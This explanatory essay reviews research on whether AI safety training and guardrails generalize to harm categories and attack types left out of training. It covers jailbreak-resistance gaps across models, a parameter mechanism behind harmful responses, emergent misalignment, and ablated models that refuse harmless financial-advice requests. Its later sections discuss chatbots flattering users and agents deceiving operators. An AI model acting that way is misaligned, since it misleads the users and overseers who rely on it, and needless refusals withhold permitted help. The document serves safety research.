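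Leaving out the training prompts made almost no difference on three topics, but on copyright the share of unsafe prompts the classifier caught fell from about three-quarters to less than half. The paper gives a single score for each version, with no measure of spread. The scores would fit a test of 60 fraud prompts, of which the classifier caught 49 with the training prompts and 48 without them, and 31 copyright prompts, of which it caught 24 with them and 14 without. If the tests are that small, the differences on fraud and violence may be only one prompt each, but the copyright drop is too large to dismiss as noise.

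### How unseen were the unseen topics?

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG has learned "higher-level semantic signals" of unsafe behaviour instead of memorising the vocabulary of each topic. But the three topics that transferred were similar to topics that stayed in the training data. WildGuardMix has a second misinformation topic, for false information that causes material harm, and a request for a fake news story about a vaccine could reasonably go under either. Fraud is similar to cyberattacks and the misuse of private information, and violence to hate speech.

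Copyright has no similar topic among the others, since a request for the full text of a novel need not mention anything violent, deceptive or hateful. The problem is who owns the text. Even with full training, LEG was much worse at marking the relevant words in copyright prompts (an F1 of 47.7) than in any other topic (67.6 to 85.8). So the results also fit a less encouraging explanation, that protection spreads to a missing topic only if a similar one remains in the training data. This is only a hypothesis, because it rests on one isolated topic out of four. Removing both misinformation topics together would be a good test.

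The test prompts on the missing topics came from the same collection as the training prompts, so although their subjects were new, their phrasing was probably similar. Changing the collection lowered performance more than removing most of the topics did. The same version of LEG scored 86.9 on WildGuardMix after training on it, but 75.6 after training on AEGIS 2.0, another collection that covers many of the same harms. Some of that difference may come from the collections' different standards for what counts as unsafe.

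LEG's training has a mild form of weakness targeting built in. It multiplies the usual loss on a prompt by

1 + δ × (1 − p)^γ

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, γ controls how quickly the extra weight fades as p rises, and δ measures how strongly the prompt's words point to that label across the training data. A prompt that the classifier gets wrong therefore counts for more. Islam and Surdeanu compared this loss, and a matching one for individual words, with the ordinary versions. The extra weight helped in 17 of 24 comparisons on other collections, but in only 5 of 12 on the collection used for training. That is a small point in favour of targeting as a way to learn something general, though many of the differences are under one point. The paper does not repeat the comparison with topics removed, which would have been the more useful experiment here.

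### A data filter that had not learned about privacy

A second omission experiment tested a filter for the data that companies use to adapt a chatbot. Harmful examples in that data can weaken the chatbot's safety training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the filter, called TOSS, in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*. It learns from a set of harmful examples which words are risky, then excludes those words from the training. The researchers left privacy harms out of that set, then added harmful privacy examples to the data that the filter had to clean.

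On HEx-PHI, a test that covers 11 kinds of harm, the adapted model's attack success rate was 87.6% without the filter and 53.0% with it. Li and colleagues take this as confirmation that the filter transfers to unseen categories.

The evidence is weaker than that. HEx-PHI is not a privacy test, and the unfiltered data seems to have included other kinds of harmful examples, so the improvement may come largely from the filter catching harms it was trained to detect. There is also no comparison with a filter trained on privacy examples, which is what made the LEG experiment informative. GPT-4o preferred the filtered model's responses to the undefended model's 91% of the time, but the filtered model still complied with more than half of the requests, so the high win rate doesn't show that the defence is good.

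### Describing the category after training

Some guardrails read a written policy along with each conversation, so a developer can add a category later without retraining. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tested whether these guardrails can apply policies that differ from the taxonomy they were trained on. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuardMix, some to give a verdict directly and some to write out their reasoning first. The table gives average F1 scores.

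| Guardrail | Standard safety tests | DynaGuardrail policies | CoSA policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail training | 77.4 | 74.6 | 82.2 |
| Trained to give a verdict | 83.2 | 87.1 | 81.8 |
| Trained to reason first | 84.1 | 87.6 | 88.2 |

DynaGuardrail's policies overlap with the training taxonomy and cover general safety, prompt injection, and bans on financial and tax advice. CoSA's policies can contradict the taxonomy, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. Training the model to give verdicts raised its score by 12.5 points on DynaGuardrail but did not raise it on CoSA, as one would expect if the model had learned the taxonomy. The version that reasoned before giving a verdict was trained on the same prompts and labels, and it gained 6 points on CoSA.

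The list of categories covered in training doesn't fully determine how far the training generalizes. Sreedhar and colleagues found that training on 500 examples with reasoning was enough to score 86.0 on CoSA. Adding conversations about staying on an assigned topic, which are not about safety, raised another reasoning model's score from 86.2 to 90.9. Presumably those conversations gave the model practice in applying whatever rules it is given.

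This is a practical way to close a gap once somebody notices it. However, the policy names the category before the model has to apply it, so the method is not strictly a test of an unnamed threat.

### Why uneven scores do not show failed transfer

A much larger study appears to show the opposite. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 language models. For each test with categories, they measured the gap between each model's best and worst category, then averaged it over the models. The average gap was 47.0 points for resistance to jailbreaks and 16.8 points for safety alignment, which covers responses to harmful content. They call this "behavioral overfitting", meaning that models have learned to handle familiar risks in a way that does not carry over to new ones.

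The jailbreak tests are divided by type of attack, such as different ways of encoding a request, while the safety tests are divided mostly by kind of harm. The 47-point gap is therefore between the attack methods covered in the previous section. The gap between kinds of harm was about a third as large.

Neither gap measures transfer, because the study tested finished models and removed nothing from their training. A low score in a category can mean that the developer left it out and nothing carried over from other categories, or that the category is difficult. LEG's F1 scores ranged from 77.4 on social stereotypes to 100 on toxic language, even though its training data covered every topic.

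A large gap between scores on trained and untrained attacks can appear even when transfer has been strong. Suppose a chatbot resists 60% of role-play attacks and 10% of attacks written in cipher. After its developer trains it on role play alone, it resists 97% of role-play attacks and 50% of cipher attacks. The gap is now 47 points, but resistance to cipher attacks has risen by 40 points without any practice on them. Someone who sees only the final scores cannot tell whether the chatbot gained this resistance during training or resisted half of cipher attacks from the start.

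Chance also widens the gap between the highest and lowest category scores, because random error tends to raise the highest and lower the lowest. If a model's true rate of resisting attacks is 80% in each of ten categories, and each category has 50 test prompts, the standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of the ten scores is then about 3.1 standard errors, or 17 points. Chance could therefore account for part of the 16.8-point gap, but not for most of the 47-point gap.

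Deniz and colleagues show that finished models are often much weaker in some categories than in others. This unevenness can be avoided. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored at least 96 out of 100 on all three jailbreak tests, whereas Grok 4 Fast scored 97 and almost 100 on two of them but 23 on PAIR, the adaptive one. To learn whether protection had transferred, the researchers would need to know what each model was trained on, or to train two versions that differ only in the category of interest.

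### A mechanism shared across harms

Another kind of evidence comes from inside the models. If a chatbot uses the same mechanism to write malware and hate speech, changing that mechanism should affect both, along with harms that nobody has listed.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports such a mechanism in three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Switching off 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters (40,000 to 80,000 in the smallest model) greatly reduced its harmful responses under eight jailbreaks that involve no training on harmful material. This held even when the researchers also kept the model from refusing. Most other abilities survived. Instruction following declined the most, partly because the models became more cautious, and they also refused harmless requests for financial advice more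 often. Later training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful responses, so the models had kept much of the underlying knowledge.

The researchers then located the relevant parameters using one kind of harm and tested the model on another. They removed requests that belonged to both, such as one for malware that steals personal data. This separated the two kinds more cleanly than in the LEG experiment, which relied on existing topic labels. Parameters located with malware alone also supported hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and almost every other pairing gave a similar result. The sets for different harms overlapped substantially with each other, but almost not at all with the parameters the model used to answer trivia questions.

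This is the best support so far for the idea that failures in different categories share a cause. If they do, a defence that acted on the shared parameters would also reduce compliance with kinds of harmful requests that nobody had named. There are two reasons not to extend this to weakness-driven curricula in general.

Orgad and colleagues changed the model's parameters directly. In their account, ordinary safety training mostly builds a refusal gate in front of the mechanism that produces harmful outputs, and they found that a model can lose either one while keeping the other. A curriculum that rewards refusals on listed attacks may therefore strengthen the gate only for those attacks, even if all harms share the mechanism behind it.

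Safety training also seems to help create the compact mechanism. The mechanism was much easier to separate from useful abilities in models with safety training than in models without it. In saved versions of OLMo 3, a separation that went beyond refusal appeared only at the stage where the model learned to prefer good responses to bad ones. The researchers suggest that the mechanism is closely tied to the topics a model has learned to refuse. All five kinds of harm they tested are standard on developers' lists of harms, so a harm that no developer had trained on might depend on other parameters.

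The shared mechanism is a poor explanation for LEG's results, because it produces harmful responses, whereas LEG recognises harmful requests. When the parameters were switched off, the chatbots could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them.

Some failures do not begin with a harmful request. Orgad and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that has learned one narrow bad habit, such as giving poor medical advice, starts to behave badly in unrelated and innocent conversations. This too depended on a small set of parameters. Switching off the parameters identified using one kind of bad advice (medical, sporting or financial) often also reduced the misalignment caused by another kind, but switching off the parameters for harmful responses did not prevent emergent misalignment. The two mechanisms are therefore distinct, though each is at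 least partly shared across the failures it produces. One would predict that a curriculum could cover every kind of harmful request and leave emergent misalignment unchanged. The experiments did not test deception or flattery, so it is unclear whether those depend on either mechanism or have their own.

### Failures of character

A taxonomy of harmful requests doesn't cover a chatbot that flatters its user or an agent that deceives its operator to finish a task, because the person asking has done nothing wrong. The fault lies in the system's goal, as it did with the mouse that learned to run to the corner of the maze. Developers usually treat this kind of fault as a matter of the model's character.

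In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of training misbehaviour out of older Claude models. One of their tests used fictional dilemmas in which the model itself could misbehave. Training on more cases like these, as a weakness-driven curriculum would, improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits, which looked for misbehaviour in other situations.

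Less direct training generalised better. In one version, the model practised advising people who faced ethical dilemmas. This cut its own misbehaviour on the fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though in those tests the model itself was tempted to misbehave. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

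A plausible explanation is that examples of correct behaviour taught the model what to do in scenes like those in the test, while advice and explanations gave it reasons that apply in other scenes. Sreedhar and colleagues' guardrails are a loose parallel, since they handled unfamiliar policies better after learning to reason. But material about many people's dilemmas may be more varied than material modelled on a single test, and that variety could produce some of the benefit. The figure of about zero also comes from only one test.

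Anthropic does not consider the problem solved. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), the company's Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement in a research plan and carries less weight than a controlled experiment. But it comes from people who can examine the models closely, and it is unflattering to the company that published it.

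A list of character failures can have the same gaps as a list of harms. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. If agents can do this reliably, developers could repair known failures much faster.

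As the title indicates, though, people had already described these ten failures well enough to measure them. The agents had a score to improve for each one, so lower rates on the ten do not show that the rate of an eleventh would also fall. The counterpart of the LEG experiment would let the agents develop a method on nine of the failures, then measure its effect on the tenth, which should not be closely related to any of the nine.
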